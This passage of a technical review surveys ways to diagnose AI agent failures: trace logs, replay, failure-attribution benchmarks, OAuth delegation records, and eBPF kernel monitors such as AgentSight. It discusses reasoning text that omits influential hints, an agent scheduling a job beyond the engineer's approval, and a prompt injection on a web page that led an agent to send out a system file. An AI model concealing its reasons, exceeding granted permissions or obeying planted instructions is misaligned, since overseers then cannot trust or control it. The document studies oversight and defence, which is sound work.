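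AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026) propose one design for such a log in *AgentTrace*. Their Python package, also called AgentTrace, wraps each public method of an agent and writes one entry when the method starts and another when it finishes or fails. These "operational" entries hold the method's name, its duration and a summary of its arguments and result. "Cognitive" entries hold text from model calls, which AgentTrace finds by searching the output for marked reasoning passages and for fields such as "plan" or "reflection". "Contextual" entries cover requests to databases, web services and file systems. All entries carry a time, a trace identifier and a span identifier, so a reader can place a plan next to the query that followed it.

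The design leaves gaps in the items listed above. The paper describes the cognitive entries as including raw prompts and completions, but the record format it specifies has only excerpts of thoughts, plans and reflections, plus the model's name and token counts. An excerpt can't show whether the second column reached the model. The wrapper also removes marked reasoning from the result before passing the result to the agent, so an agent whose code uses that reasoning could behave differently under observation. AlSayyad and colleagues report no experiment. They describe the overhead as minimal without measuring it, and they did not test whether the logs help anyone find a fault.

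### Does the reasoning text give the real reason?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can leave out something that influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues tested for such omissions in 2025 by adding six kinds of hint to questions. If a model switches to the hinted answer when the hint is added, the hint very probably caused the change, and a faithful account should mention it. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that models disclosed the hint in well under 20 per cent of cases. That figure is a rough summary, since the rate differed between models and kinds of hint. Training that rewarded correct answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. Chen and colleagues concluded that reading the reasoning can reveal unwanted behaviour but can't rule it out.

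An investigator can therefore use the text to find possible causes, but not to rule them out. If the sub-agent wrote that it took the first column because the old report had also used the first one, the engineer has a lead to test. But the order of the columns may have affected the choice even if the sub-agent wrote nothing about it.

Another way to test whether an answer depended on the written reasoning is to alter that reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes. If the answer stays the same after these changes, it probably didn't depend much on the text. One of the studies in *One Faithful Pass* found that models rely more on their written reasoning when a problem needs heavy computation. Choosing between two columns needs very little computation, so the sub-agent could easily have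 written a reasonable paragraph that had no influence on its choice.

Published rates of unfaithful reasoning also depend on how researchers read the text. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared the conclusions in agents' reasoning with what the agents then did. The mismatch rate differed about tenfold depending on whether researchers found the conclusion with a crude phrase search or read it from an explicit tag in which the model stated its decision. The agents generally carried out their stated decisions, and their errors came earlier, when they drew wrong conclusions from their own reasoning. Readers can therefore compare a decision with the tool call more reliably if the harness asks the model to put the decision in a fixed field.

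### Why the same input can give a different output

The simplest check is to send the saved input to the model again, but the answer may differ even if nothing has changed. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draws that cause much of this variation, because the software then always picks the most probable token. Outputs can still differ because of rounding.

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of an addition can change its result. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. A model's score for each possible next token comes from a huge number of such sums. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software may split up the sums differently for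 a large batch than for a small one, so the same input can get slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is. This rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost tied it can change which one the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token.

Deterministic inference avoids the problem by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. It is slower because the software can no longer choose the fastest way to split the work for the current load. Only the model's operator can switch it on, and if the software draws tokens at random, the operator must also save the random number generator's seed. Even then, a perfect replay would only repeat the model's choice of the wrong column without explaining it.

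Replaying more than one model call also requires the environment to behave as it did the first time. Shen and colleagues re-executed the recorded commands of coding runs in fresh containers and compared each result with the original, after masking details such as timestamps and temporary file names. They could reconstruct 70 of 94 runs. The other 24 printed values that changed from one execution to the next.

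### Testing a cause by changing one input

A model can make different choices when given the same input, so an investigator can test what influenced a choice by measuring how often it recurs. The investigator sends the saved input from just before the choice to the same model version many times and counts how often the model makes that choice, then changes one thing in the input and counts again. If the rate changes by more than chance would explain, the changed item influenced the choice.

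Suppose the engineer suspects that the sub-agent simply took whichever sales column came first. The counts below are invented.

| Change to the saved input | Restarts | Times the model chose sales before refunds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 34 (85%) |
| A different date in the opening line | 40 | 33 (83%) |
| The two sales columns swapped | 40 | 12 (30%) |

Changing the date is a control, to check that an irrelevant edit doesn't shift the rate by itself. Swapping the columns lowers the rate by 55 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 37 to 73, so column order matters.

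The engineer wants to know about one particular run, though, and the model sometimes chose the column for sales before refunds even after the swap. If the two rates are exact, and 100 runs could each be tried in both column orders with the same random draws, 85 would choose that column in the original order and 30 in the swapped order. At most 30 of the 85 would choose it in both orders, so at least 55 of them, or 65 per cent, would choose differently after the swap. Only 15 runs would not choose it in the original order, so at least 15 of the 30 must come from the 85. That leaves at most 70 of the 85, or 82 per cent, that would choose differently. The probability that the column order made the difference in the actual run is therefore between 65 and 82 per cent. More restarts would not narrow that range to a single value, because nobody can rerun the original draws with a different input.

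The test also covers only the causes someone thinks to try, and two inputs may have a combined effect. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) presents open-source software for such experiments. The software resamples a step, compares the distributions of final outcomes, and can divide the effect among several interacting steps. Its validation used synthetic cases with known answers.

Testing a single choice takes little compute, since each of the 120 restarts in the example needs only one model call. To learn whether the choice made the whole run fail, the investigator has to run each restart to the end in a restored environment.

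### How well can anyone find the faulty step?

In most investigations, nobody knows at the start which choice caused the failure. A run may contain dozens of choices, and the easiest way to find the bad one is to have a person or another model read the trace. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, labelled with the agent and the step responsible. The best automated method identified the agent in 53.5 per cent of failures, but the step in only 14.2 per cent. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) annotates the errors in 148 long traces, and the best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 per cent.

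Results from 2026 are better, though still poor on failures that arose naturally. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked people to mark the first mistake in each run, judged on what the agent knew at the time. Two annotators agreed fairly well on the step, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The strongest of six large models found that step in 26.8 per cent of software-engineering runs and 32.3 per cent of computer-use runs. A much smaller model that Rahman and colleagues trained on such labels did better. The method in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which looks for the evidence that triggered each error, averaged 34.1 per cent across several kinds of task, against 25.7 per cent when the same model only read the failed run.

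Part of the difficulty is that a failure may not have a single faulty step. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) reports that the 148 TRAIL traces contain 841 labelled errors, an average of nearly six per trace. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that more than one step can reasonably be identified as the source of a failure, and reports that models do well at this task when the scoring allows for that.

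A high score can also be weak evidence that a method can identify the cause of a failure. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that a rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time in their data. Most of the failures in their own collection were omissions, in which the agent stopped too early, and by convention these are labelled near the end of the run. Replay could confirm that a particular step put success out of reach in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the last-step rule did about as well as guessing.

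Shen and colleagues estimated how much each step in a failed coding run reduced the agent's chance of success. They repeatedly restarted the agent from saved points in the run to estimate *V(hₜ)*, the probability that it would still succeed after the history *hₜ* with the steps it had left. The loss at step *t* is *Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)*. Over a failed run, the losses add up to the agent's chance of success at the start. This method can therefore assign measured shares of the blame to several steps, whereas the definition quoted earlier only classifies each step as faulty or not.

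They did this for 47 failures of one agent, with about 331 restarts per failure, and asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each. The chance of success did not fall at 66 per cent of the marked steps. Only 7 of 188 answers named the step where it fell most. That was usually a harmless-looking step in which the agent read something and formed a wrong idea. In one run, a file search that led the agent to the wrong part of the code cut its success from 9 of 32 restarts to none of 32. The models more often marked the later edit that put the wrong idea into the code. The experiment also tested 10 steps that a human annotator had marked, and the chance of success did not fall at 5 of them.

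This doesn't prove that the labels were wrong. A step can be a real mistake and still not cause the failure, because the agent would usually have recovered from it. But to explain the failure, an investigator needs to know which step reduced the chance of success, and apparently can't tell that from reading the trace. Restarting the run from different steps doesn't always identify that step either. In 30 of the 47 failures, no single step accounted for half of the losses in the chance of success, and in simulations the full procedure identified the exact step only 28 per cent of the time. Results were similar for a second agent, but it came from the same model family.

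A diagnosis can still be useful without identifying the original cause. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) had a model read a failed run in a simulated back office and propose one replacement action at one step. They restored the state before that step, executed the replacement and let the original agent continue, repeating this five times. They then did the same with the agent's original action as a placebo and subtracted its success rate. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised success by 51.3 percentage points across 62 failures, although the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. Forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points, so that shortcut, which works on some labelled benchmarks, fails here.

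Diagnosis was easier here because the simulated office is fully deterministic and Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent repeated reliably. They acknowledge that an action can rescue a run without correcting what first went wrong. According to their summary of earlier work, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) showed that diagnosis improves when investigators have complete traces and an environment they can run again, which is a good reason to save the full input as well as the span names.

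### Planting a fault to check the diagnosis

Fault injection avoids disagreements over labels by producing failures whose cause the tester already knows. The tester takes a successful run, replays it exactly up to some step, inserts an error and lets the agent continue. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures made this way from 26 benchmarks. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset includes only errors that turned a success into a failure. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) describes a variant that restarts the agent at a random step with an instruction to make a particular kind of error, and labels that step as the cause if the run fails. Agents also fail by chance, so some of these runs might have failed without the planted error, and a placebo like the one in *ReplayRCA* would show how many.

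Planted faults can be much easier to find than natural ones. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left the single-agent runs of *Who&When Pro* out of its tests because attribution on them was "nearly saturated". Planted faults are probably easier because each is a single, abrupt departure from a run that was going well, whereas many natural faults build up over several steps. A method should at least find planted faults, but one that does may still do badly on natural ones.

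Companies can plant faults in their own systems too. The llmmas-otel tool can add delays, drop or shorten messages between agents, and make tool calls time out or return malformed results. Seyedghorban and colleagues tested it only with delays. The tool does not diagnose faults, but it marks each affected span with the type of fault and the rule that triggered it. A tester has to remove those marks before giving the trace to an investigator, because they contain the correct answer.

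Such an exercise tests both the investigator and the record. In the sales-report case, a tester could delete the column of sales after refunds from the query result before the model receives it. An investigator who has the model's exact input can compare it with the database and see that the column is missing. With only span names, durations and token counts, even a skilled investigator would probably blame the model for overlooking a column it never received.

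## How can each action be tied to the permission it used?

The orders database records the sub-agent's query in its own audit log. If the sub-agent logged in with the engineer's credentials, the entry names only the engineer, but a reader needs four facts.

| Fact | In the sales-report case |
|---|---|
| Permission granted | The engineer let the agent read the orders database and edit the report script |
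| Permission used | Reading the orders table |
| Identity that acted | The sub-agent, `database-reader` |
| Person on whose behalf it acted | The engineer |

The account an agent uses may permit more than the engineer approved. Suppose the engineer approved only the reading and the editing. The sub-agent could still schedule the two o'clock job, because its request reached the scheduler under the engineer's account, which has permission to schedule jobs. A log that records only the account's permissions would not show that the agent exceeded the engineer's approval.

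In *The agent observability gap*, software engineer Khare claims that most agent frameworks don't log permission checks. He offers no data, but Wang and colleagues' survey of agent logging also found that permissions are among the less commonly recorded items. Khare wants the log to include refusals as well as grants. A refused request changes nothing in the target system, so the record of the check may be the only sign that the agent tried.

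### What an OAuth token records

Many services use OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access without sharing a password. An authorization server issues an access token, often after asking the person for approval, and the program sends the token with each request. The token's scope lists the kinds of access it allows. Many tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), signed sets of named values called claims.

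*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies this arrangement to agents. It is a draft written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards, and it puts the agent's identity in the `client_id` claim and the user's in `sub`. A database that logged both claims would show that an agent made the query for the engineer.

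A chain of agents needs more than these two claims. In a token exchange, a program trades one token for another at the authorization server, for instance to get a narrower one for a single database. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), the standard also known as RFC 8693, separates impersonation from delegation. When an agent impersonates the engineer, the new token identifies only the engineer, and the database can't tell them apart. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity. It sends the server one token for the engineer and one for itself, and the server can combine them into a token with an `act` (actor) claim. For the sub-agent's query, the main claims might be:

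```
{ "sub": "engineer@company.example",
  "aud": "orders-database",
  "scope": "orders.read",
  "act": { "sub": "database-reader",
           "act": { "sub": "report-repair" } } }
```

The outer `act` claim identifies the current actor, and the nested `act` identifies the agent that held the authority before it. The `aud` (audience) claim identifies the service that should accept the token. A single token therefore records the person, the acting agent, the chain of delegation between them and the permission.

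The standard doesn't guarantee that such a token will exist, because the authorization server decides whether to issue one. A service that receives the token must ignore the nested earlier actors when deciding on access, so it can enforce its rules correctly without logging them. The exchange also doesn't create a lasting link between the old token and the new one. Extending the engineer's original token doesn't change the new one, and revoking the original may or may not cancel the new one, depending on the implementation. The standard also has no rule for an agent that exchanges its token twice, so the same name can appear twice in the chain and look like a hand-over.

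Another claim in the standard, `may_act`, comes closer to recording the permission granted. In the engineer's token, this claim can name `report-repair` as a program that may act for the engineer. But it has no place for the task, so a grant to repair the report would look the same as a grant to do anything else.

Anyone who finds a live token in a log may be able to use it, so Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging its identifier or a hash instead. An investigator can use a hash to match two entries but can't read the token's claims from it, so the authorization server has to keep a record of the tokens it issued for at least as long as the logs that refer to them are kept.

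The chain can also break at a tool. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that a tool exchange the agent's token for one meant for the database instead of forwarding it. If an MCP server logs in to the database with one fixed account, the queries of all forty agents appear under that account.

### Which program held the credential?

An `act` claim is reliable only if the authorization server can verify that it is dealing with `database-reader`. Setting up a password by hand for every sandbox is impractical when each one lasts a few minutes. SPIFFE, an open framework for identifying running programs, or *workloads*, lets companies issue credentials automatically. When a sandbox starts, a provisioning component checks the platform's records of it, such as which software it runs and where. If these match the company's rules, the component issues a short-lived credential for an identifier such as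 `spiffe://company.example/agents/database-reader`, and renews it while the sandbox runs. Most of these credentials are tied to a private key, which the workload uses to prove that the identifier belongs to it.

Kasselman and colleagues require every agent to have exactly one workload identifier. They advise against static API keys, which are long-lived secret strings that anyone with a copy can use and that don't identify the holder. A workload identifier can outlast the sandbox, which helps anyone reading the logs after the platform has deleted the sandbox. But it may identify a program rather than a single run. If a company gives all forty copies of `database-reader` the same identifier, the log can't show which copy made the query.

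Proxies can also hide which agent made a request. An agent and a database can exchange certificates when they connect directly. If a proxy accepts the agent's connection and opens its own to the database, the database receives the proxy's certificate instead of the agent's. A signed proof attached to each request can pass through the proxy and still identify the agent.

A person's approval can also be hard to interpret, even when a span records the wait for it, as in Claude Code's traces. Under the IETF draft, a click in the agent's own window isn't sufficient authorization. The authorization server has to issue a grant, perhaps after sending a request to the engineer's phone, and the grant leaves a record outside the agent's program.

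### Cloud credentials and audit logs

Cloud providers have their own versions of these mechanisms. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a program can assume a role (a named set of permissions) and receive temporary keys. The requester can attach *session tags*, which are name-value pairs such as `task=report-repair`, and access rules can refer to them. CloudTrail, the AWS audit log, records the tags when it logs the request that created the session. Entries for later actions identify the role, the session name and the temporary key. To learn which tags applied to an action, an investigator has to use the key's identifier to find the earlier entry.

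AWS also has a field called *source identity*, which can hold the engineer's user name. It appears in the entries for later actions as well and stays the same if the program uses one role to assume another. The field is optional, so a company has to require it before any agent runs.

Google Cloud's audit entries can include a list called `authorizationInfo`, which shows the permissions the service checked and whether the caller held each one. This is close to a direct record of the permission used, but it doesn't identify the human decision to grant that permission, and one permission can come from several grants. A separate field can list the service accounts a request passed through, much like nested `act` claims.

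### Identity standards under discussion in 2026

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a signed token that a company's services pass along while they handle a single request, unlike an access token, which usually covers many. The token must include a unique transaction identifier (`txn`), the user or workload it represents, its scope, and the workload that requested it. If every service logs `txn`, an investigator can group the transaction's internal calls even where tracing failed.

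These tokens last for minutes at most (six in the draft's example) and are valid only within one *trust domain*, a group of systems under common security rules. The draft allows a scheduled task to request a token in a user's name. The two o'clock job could therefore get a token with the engineer in `sub`, but it would have a new `txn`, and none of its required fields would link it to the afternoon's repair.

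Several people have proposed ways to carry a longer delegation history. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving and checking a delegation path over several exchanges. It proposes six profiles, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types.

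*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes keeping `sub` and `act` fixed from the start of a transaction and updating a separate claim each time a new agent takes over. Under RFC 8693, `act` itself grows with each hand-over, so an investigator at a company that used both would have to look for the chain of delegation in two places. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines delegation over several steps with evidence that the user consented, which would help record the permission granted. Both proposals are individual drafts, not standards.

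The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has progressed further at the IETF, where the working group on workload identity adopted it. By September 2026, the draft's status page listed a working-group draft as its replacement. The July version requires durable, tamper-evident audit logs of authorization decisions, and enough monitoring to reconstruct an agent's behaviour and authorization afterwards.

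The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a request for comments, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, how to connect its identity to a human's, and how to tie its actions back to a human's authorization. The paper lists OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP among the standards a demonstration project might use, but recommends no design. Galluzzo (2026) reports over 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an announcement of a November talk.

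### The execution graph and the authority graph

Tying an action to its authorization takes more than adding names to a log. Mishra and Sharad (2026) argue in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that ordinary telemetry can't in general show which actions belonged to which delegation. Both work at Splunk, a log-analysis company owned by Cisco that might sell the kind of remedy they propose.

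Let *E* be the set of recorded events, such as queries and edits. The *execution graph*, *G_exec = (E, R_causal)*, connects causally related events, for example through the parent links between spans. Let *D* be the set of delegations. The *authority graph*, *G_auth = (D, R_lineage)*, has an edge from *d* to *d′* if *d′* was created under *d*, as when an agent passes part of its authority to a sub-agent. The authority graph has no cycles, so every delegation has a definite set of descendants.

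A third relation, *R_auth ⊆ D × E*, connects the two graphs. It contains the pair *(d, e)* if event *e* took place under delegation *d*. *R_auth* is needed to find everything the agent did with the engineer's grant. Ordinary telemetry supplies only *E*, *R_causal* and *attr* (the attributes of each event, such as actor, action, resource and time).

The proposition is that if *attr* does not encode delegation, two different versions of *R_auth* can produce exactly the same telemetry. No method that works from the telemetry alone can then tell which version is true. The proof treats the telemetry as the output of a function that discards *R_auth*:

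*F(E, R_causal, attr, D, R_auth) = (E, R_causal, attr)*

Suppose there are *n* events, where *n* is at least two, and each is assigned to one of two delegations, *d₁* or *d₂*. If each delegation gets at least one event, there are *2ⁿ − 2* possible assignments, which is 62 for six events. *F* returns the same telemetry for all of them because its output doesn't depend on *R_auth*.

Mishra and Sharad illustrate this with six events from one agent, which holds two delegations at once and uses Google Drive, the chat service Slack and the company wiki Confluence. They compare assigning the events by trace with assigning them by tool. As printed, the example fails because trace A contains exactly the Drive events, so the two assignments are identical. The last column of the table gives an alternative assignment that does differ.

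| Event | Action | Trace | Assigned by trace or by tool | A different assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e₁* | Read a Drive file | A | *d₁* | *d₁* |
| *e₂* | Read a Slack channel | B | *d₂* | *d₁* |
| *e₃* | Read another Drive file | A | *d₁* | *d₂* |
| *e₄* | Read a Confluence page | B | *d₂* | *d₂* |
| *e₅* | Post in Slack | B | *d₂* | *d₁* |
| *e₆* | Write a Drive file | A | *d₁* | *d₂* |

In the last column, the agent's first task is to read a file and a channel and post a summary, and its second is to read a file and a wiki page and write a document. This division is at least as plausible as a division by tool, and the log would look the same. The mistake doesn't affect the proof, which works for any two different subsets.

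The proof is correct, but it assumes that the telemetry has no delegation field, and it follows almost directly that nobody can always recover the delegation from it. The proof also treats every assignment of events to delegations as possible, whereas real grants have limits. If *d₁* had covered only Drive, the Slack and Confluence events would have to belong to *d₂*. The proposition therefore shows that reconstruction can fail, but not how often an investigator would get it wrong.

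### Do token claims already identify the delegation?

The proposition doesn't apply to an event whose log entry identifies the delegation. Tokens and cloud credentials carry several identifiers that might do this.

| Field | What it identifies | Why it may not identify the delegation |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | The user | It is the same for every grant the user makes |
| `client_id` | The agent | It is the same for every task the agent gets |
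| `act` | The current agent and earlier ones | Two tasks can pass through the same agents |
| SPIFFE identifier | A workload | One workload can serve many grants |
| `txn` | One transaction | A delegation can cover many transactions |
| Session tag | Whatever the requester chose | It works only if the requester put a delegation identifier there |

If the engineer made only one grant to the agent that week, `sub` and `client_id` are enough to identify it. But the engineer may also have asked the same agent to prepare sales figures for a board meeting. Both tasks involve the orders table, and their tokens can have the same user, agents and scope. The claims then show who acted for whom, but not for which task.

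None of the standard claims in the table currently identifies the grant, but an authorization server could add its own claim to a JWT with the grant's identifier. The main obstacle is agreement, because authorization servers would have to copy the identifier into every exchanged token, and target systems would have to log it under a name that others recognize.

### Why a session identifier falls short

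Stamping every event with a session or task identifier is simpler, but Mishra and Sharad give three reasons why it fails. Agents on different platforms start separate sessions, so one delegation is split across several. Retries can also start new sessions. Finally, a flat identifier can't represent which session descends from which. If the first agent's session is 57 and the sub-agent's is 58, a reader can't tell from the numbers that the sub-agent worked under the first agent's authority.

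Even a field named `delegation_id` wouldn't be enough by itself. If any program can write any value there, a faulty agent can record its actions under somebody else's grant. If a company reuses a value, a search for it returns actions from two tasks. A search for everything done under the engineer's grant will miss the sub-agent's actions unless the record links the sub-agent's delegation to its parent delegation. Different tools may describe the same action in different words. An empty field could mean that the agent had no delegation or that the telemetry lost the value.

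The Common Information Model (CIM) that Mishra and Sharad propose therefore includes rules as well as fields. Each identifier must refer to one stable grant, and delegations and traces may overlap in any way. Sub-agents must inherit their parent's delegation or link to it, and all tools must use the same vocabulary of actions. If the record will be used as evidence, the identifier must also be tied to an authenticated person or service.

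### How the gateway records a delegation

A gateway applies these rules while the agent works. It can be a proxy beside the agent, a wrapper in the agent's software, or part of the MCP connection. For the sales report, it would work as follows.

1. The engineer starts the task. The gateway verifies who the engineer is, creates an identifier such as `del_41`, and stores it with the engineer's identity and the time.
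2. The first agent starts `database-reader`. The gateway either lets the sub-agent use `del_41` or creates `del_42` with `del_41` as its parent.
3. The sub-agent calls a tool. The gateway adds the delegation, the agent and the tool to the record, along with the trace identifier if there is one.
4. The gateway translates the tool's own name for the operation into a common verb. The basic verbs are read, write, share and invoke, so `get` and `download` both become "read", and `createLink` becomes "share".
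5. If a call arrives with no delegation, the gateway records it anyway and marks the delegation as unknown.

The gateway treats labels supplied by the agent as hints. If a label names one person but the authenticated connection belongs to another, the gateway uses the identity from the connection and can log the conflict.

The translation in step 4 relies on tool names so that the gateway doesn't need to read the contents of a call. That protects private data and works well for a tool called `readFile`. But a tool called `run_query` can either read the orders table or delete it under the same name. To tell the two apart, the company would have to offer separate tools for reading and writing or let the gateway inspect the query.

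With these records, a single search can return every resource touched under `del_41` and its descendants. An investigator can also look for *drift*, meaning new kinds of use without a new grant. In an example from Mishra and Sharad, a user asks an agent to summarize the quarter's sales. The agent reads the sales spreadsheet and searches customer records, then opens a table of employees' pay and shares a detailed breakdown in a large Slack channel. Their method lists each combination of tool, action, resource type and sensitivity that appears under the delegation. It flags a serious new combination, such as when the agent first shares confidential data, if no approval accompanied it.

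Drift justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that the agent exceeded its permission. The minimal record includes the delegation's identifier but has no field for the scope of the grant. To find out whether the engineer had allowed scheduling, an investigator would have to check the authorization server or another record of what the engineer approved.

### How well does it work?

Mishra and Sharad tested the model mainly on synthetic data, with 3,000 runs of each of three workflows. In the first, an agent reads from several tools in parallel and then writes up the result. The second has cooperating agents that pass authority to each other, and the third has many retries. For each delegation, they counted the causal components, which are the separate groups its events form when connected only by causal links.

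They also tried to recover each delegation without a delegation field, using traces, closeness in time, or a hybrid of traces, sessions, time and identity. *Recall* is the share of a delegation's events that a method put in the right group. The figures in brackets are the 95th percentile for components and the 5th percentile for recall.

| Workflow | Components per delegation, median | Recall by trace, median | Recall by time, median | Recall by hybrid, median |
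|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads | 35 (43) | 0.06 (0.03) | 1 (0.79) | 1 (1) |
| Cooperating agents | 1 (1) | 1 (0.50) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Retries | 55 (64) | 0.04 (0.03) | 1 (0.68) | 1 (1) |

Someone who treated each trace as a complete task would see only a few per cent of a typical delegation in the first and third workflows. These figures come from a generator that Mishra and Sharad configured to strain the older methods, so they aren't evidence that companies' agents behave the same way. The workflow with cooperating agents was an easy case because the generator gave each delegation one connected trace. It therefore didn't test the situation where the authority graph should help most, when a sub-agent's trace is disconnected from its parent's.

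A method can also achieve high recall by grouping too many events together. Putting all events into one group would give a recall of 1 but be useless, and the paper doesn't report what share of each group belonged there. It does report "ambiguity", the number of groupings consistent with the telemetry, where 1 is best. For cooperating agents, the median was 10,856 for grouping by time and 107,718 for the hybrid. But low ambiguity doesn't mean that the grouping is right. Grouping by trace had a median ambiguity of 1 in all three workflows, including the two where it missed over 90 per cent of a typical delegation.

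Two of these numbers are assigned to different methods in the paper's text and its results table. In the text, 10,856 is the figure for grouping by trace and 0.79 is the figure for the hybrid, but in the table both are for grouping by time. This report follows the table. If the table is right, the hybrid lost no events even at the 5th percentile, so its recall there was reliable, contrary to the text. The remaining objection to the hybrid would be that it mixes delegations together.

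The proposed model scores perfectly on both measures by construction, as Mishra and Sharad acknowledge. The gateway writes the delegation into each event and also supplied the correct answers for the test. The scores apply only to events that passed through the gateway. Its coverage was set at 80 per cent in the synthetic data, so the scores exclude a substantial share of the agents' actions, and finding those actions is a separate problem.

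The overhead measurements are more informative, since they come from running software. In a small deployment with about 70,000 events, the delegation fields added 247 bytes to an average event of 341 bytes, or 72 per cent. The gateway added 0.01 milliseconds to a typical tool call and 0.29 milliseconds at the 95th percentile, which is negligible next to the time a language model call takes. Searches took about as long as before. Mishra and Sharad expect the overhead to be higher in a large system. They also count 1 to 3 operations to write a typical search with their model, against 6 to 14 without it, but they wrote both versions of the searches.

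In the sales-report case, the gateway would record the sub-agent's query and its request to the scheduler under the engineer's delegation. At 2 a.m. the scheduler starts the job by itself, and the job's script connects directly to the database without a tool call. The record therefore doesn't link the query that produces the wrong totals to any delegation, unless someone has changed the scheduler to store the delegation's identifier with the job and the script to log it.

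## How can effects outside the agent's own program be seen?

When the sub-agent in the sales-report case tests its edited script, the single span for the shell command may cover several programs. The shell starts a child process for the script, and the script replaces the old spreadsheet and may start another program to convert the new one to a PDF. None of these programs has to emit telemetry.

Ordinary programs have to go through the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, to reach the disk or the network. They do this with *system calls*, such as `execve` to run a program, `openat` to open a file or `connect` to open a network connection. A monitor in the kernel can therefore record these calls even from programs that nobody has instrumented.

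### How eBPF probes work

On Linux, most recent monitors of this kind use eBPF, which lets an administrator run small programs, called probes here, inside the kernel. The kernel first verifies that a probe will always finish and will use memory safely. The administrator then attaches it to a chosen point in the kernel's code. Whenever a process reaches that point, the probe runs and can copy the call's arguments and the process's identity into a buffer for an ordinary program to collect. The monitored programs don't need any changes.

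Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, compare four types of probe.

| Type | Where it attaches | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracepoint | Fixed points, including the start and end of system calls | Stable across kernel versions | Copies a fixed set of arguments every time |
| Kprobe, uprobe | Nearly any kernel function (kprobe) or function in an ordinary program (uprobe) | Widest reach | Interrupts the processor, and may stop working after an update |
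| Tracing | Kernel functions | Cheapest per event | May stop working after an update |
| LSM | The kernel's security checks | Gets the arguments and the verdict together | Covers only operations that have such a check |

A probe at the start of a system call records only an attempt, which the kernel may still refuse, so a second probe has to record the result. An LSM probe doesn't need a second probe if it runs after all the other security checks have approved the operation. In a test that created 50,000 files, Houssel and colleagues found that an LSM probe added 7.3 per cent to processor time, against 10.0 per cent for a pair of tracing probes at the same place. Recording network connections and new processes added much less overhead.

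Recording an agent's conversations with a model requires a different kind of probe. The harness encrypts its requests before sending them, so a network monitor captures only encrypted bytes. But most programs use a library such as OpenSSL, which encrypts outgoing text with the function `SSL_write` and decrypts incoming text with `SSL_read`. Uprobes on these two functions can copy the request before encryption and the response after decryption, so an investigator can see what the harness sent even if it saved nothing. An agent program with its own built-in encryption code needs separate probes on the equivalent functions in that code.

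### AgentSight: ancestry, timing and arguments

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records both model traffic and system calls, then infers which response led to which action.

1. Uprobes copy the text of requests and responses at the encryption library, and other probes record new processes, opened files and network connections.
2. AgentSight builds a family tree of processes. It keeps events from the agent and its descendants and discards the rest inside the kernel.
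3. It looks for actions shortly after a model response, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
4. It compares file names, web addresses and commands in the response with the arguments of the system calls that follow.
5. It passes the combined record to a second model, which looks for suspicious behaviour and explains its findings.

When the agent tests the sales script, the model's response contains the script's name, and a fraction of a second later a descendant of the agent runs a file with that name. Name, timing and ancestry all link the run to the response. The old spreadsheet is deleted eight seconds later, and the response doesn't mention that file, so only ancestry links the deletion to the command.

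Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slowed an agent on three tasks, running each task three times with it and three times without. With AgentSight, exploring a code repository took 3.4 per cent longer, writing code 4.9 per cent longer and compiling a program 0.4 per cent longer. With so few runs, the smallest figure may be due to chance.

In one AgentSight test, a hidden instruction on a web page led an agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, which a person could read in a few minutes, and a second model identified that the agent's actions didn't fit its task. But the paper doesn't measure how often AgentSight links an action to the wrong response or misses a link, and either error would make the merged record less reliable.

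### AgentLoupe: a label that stays on the file

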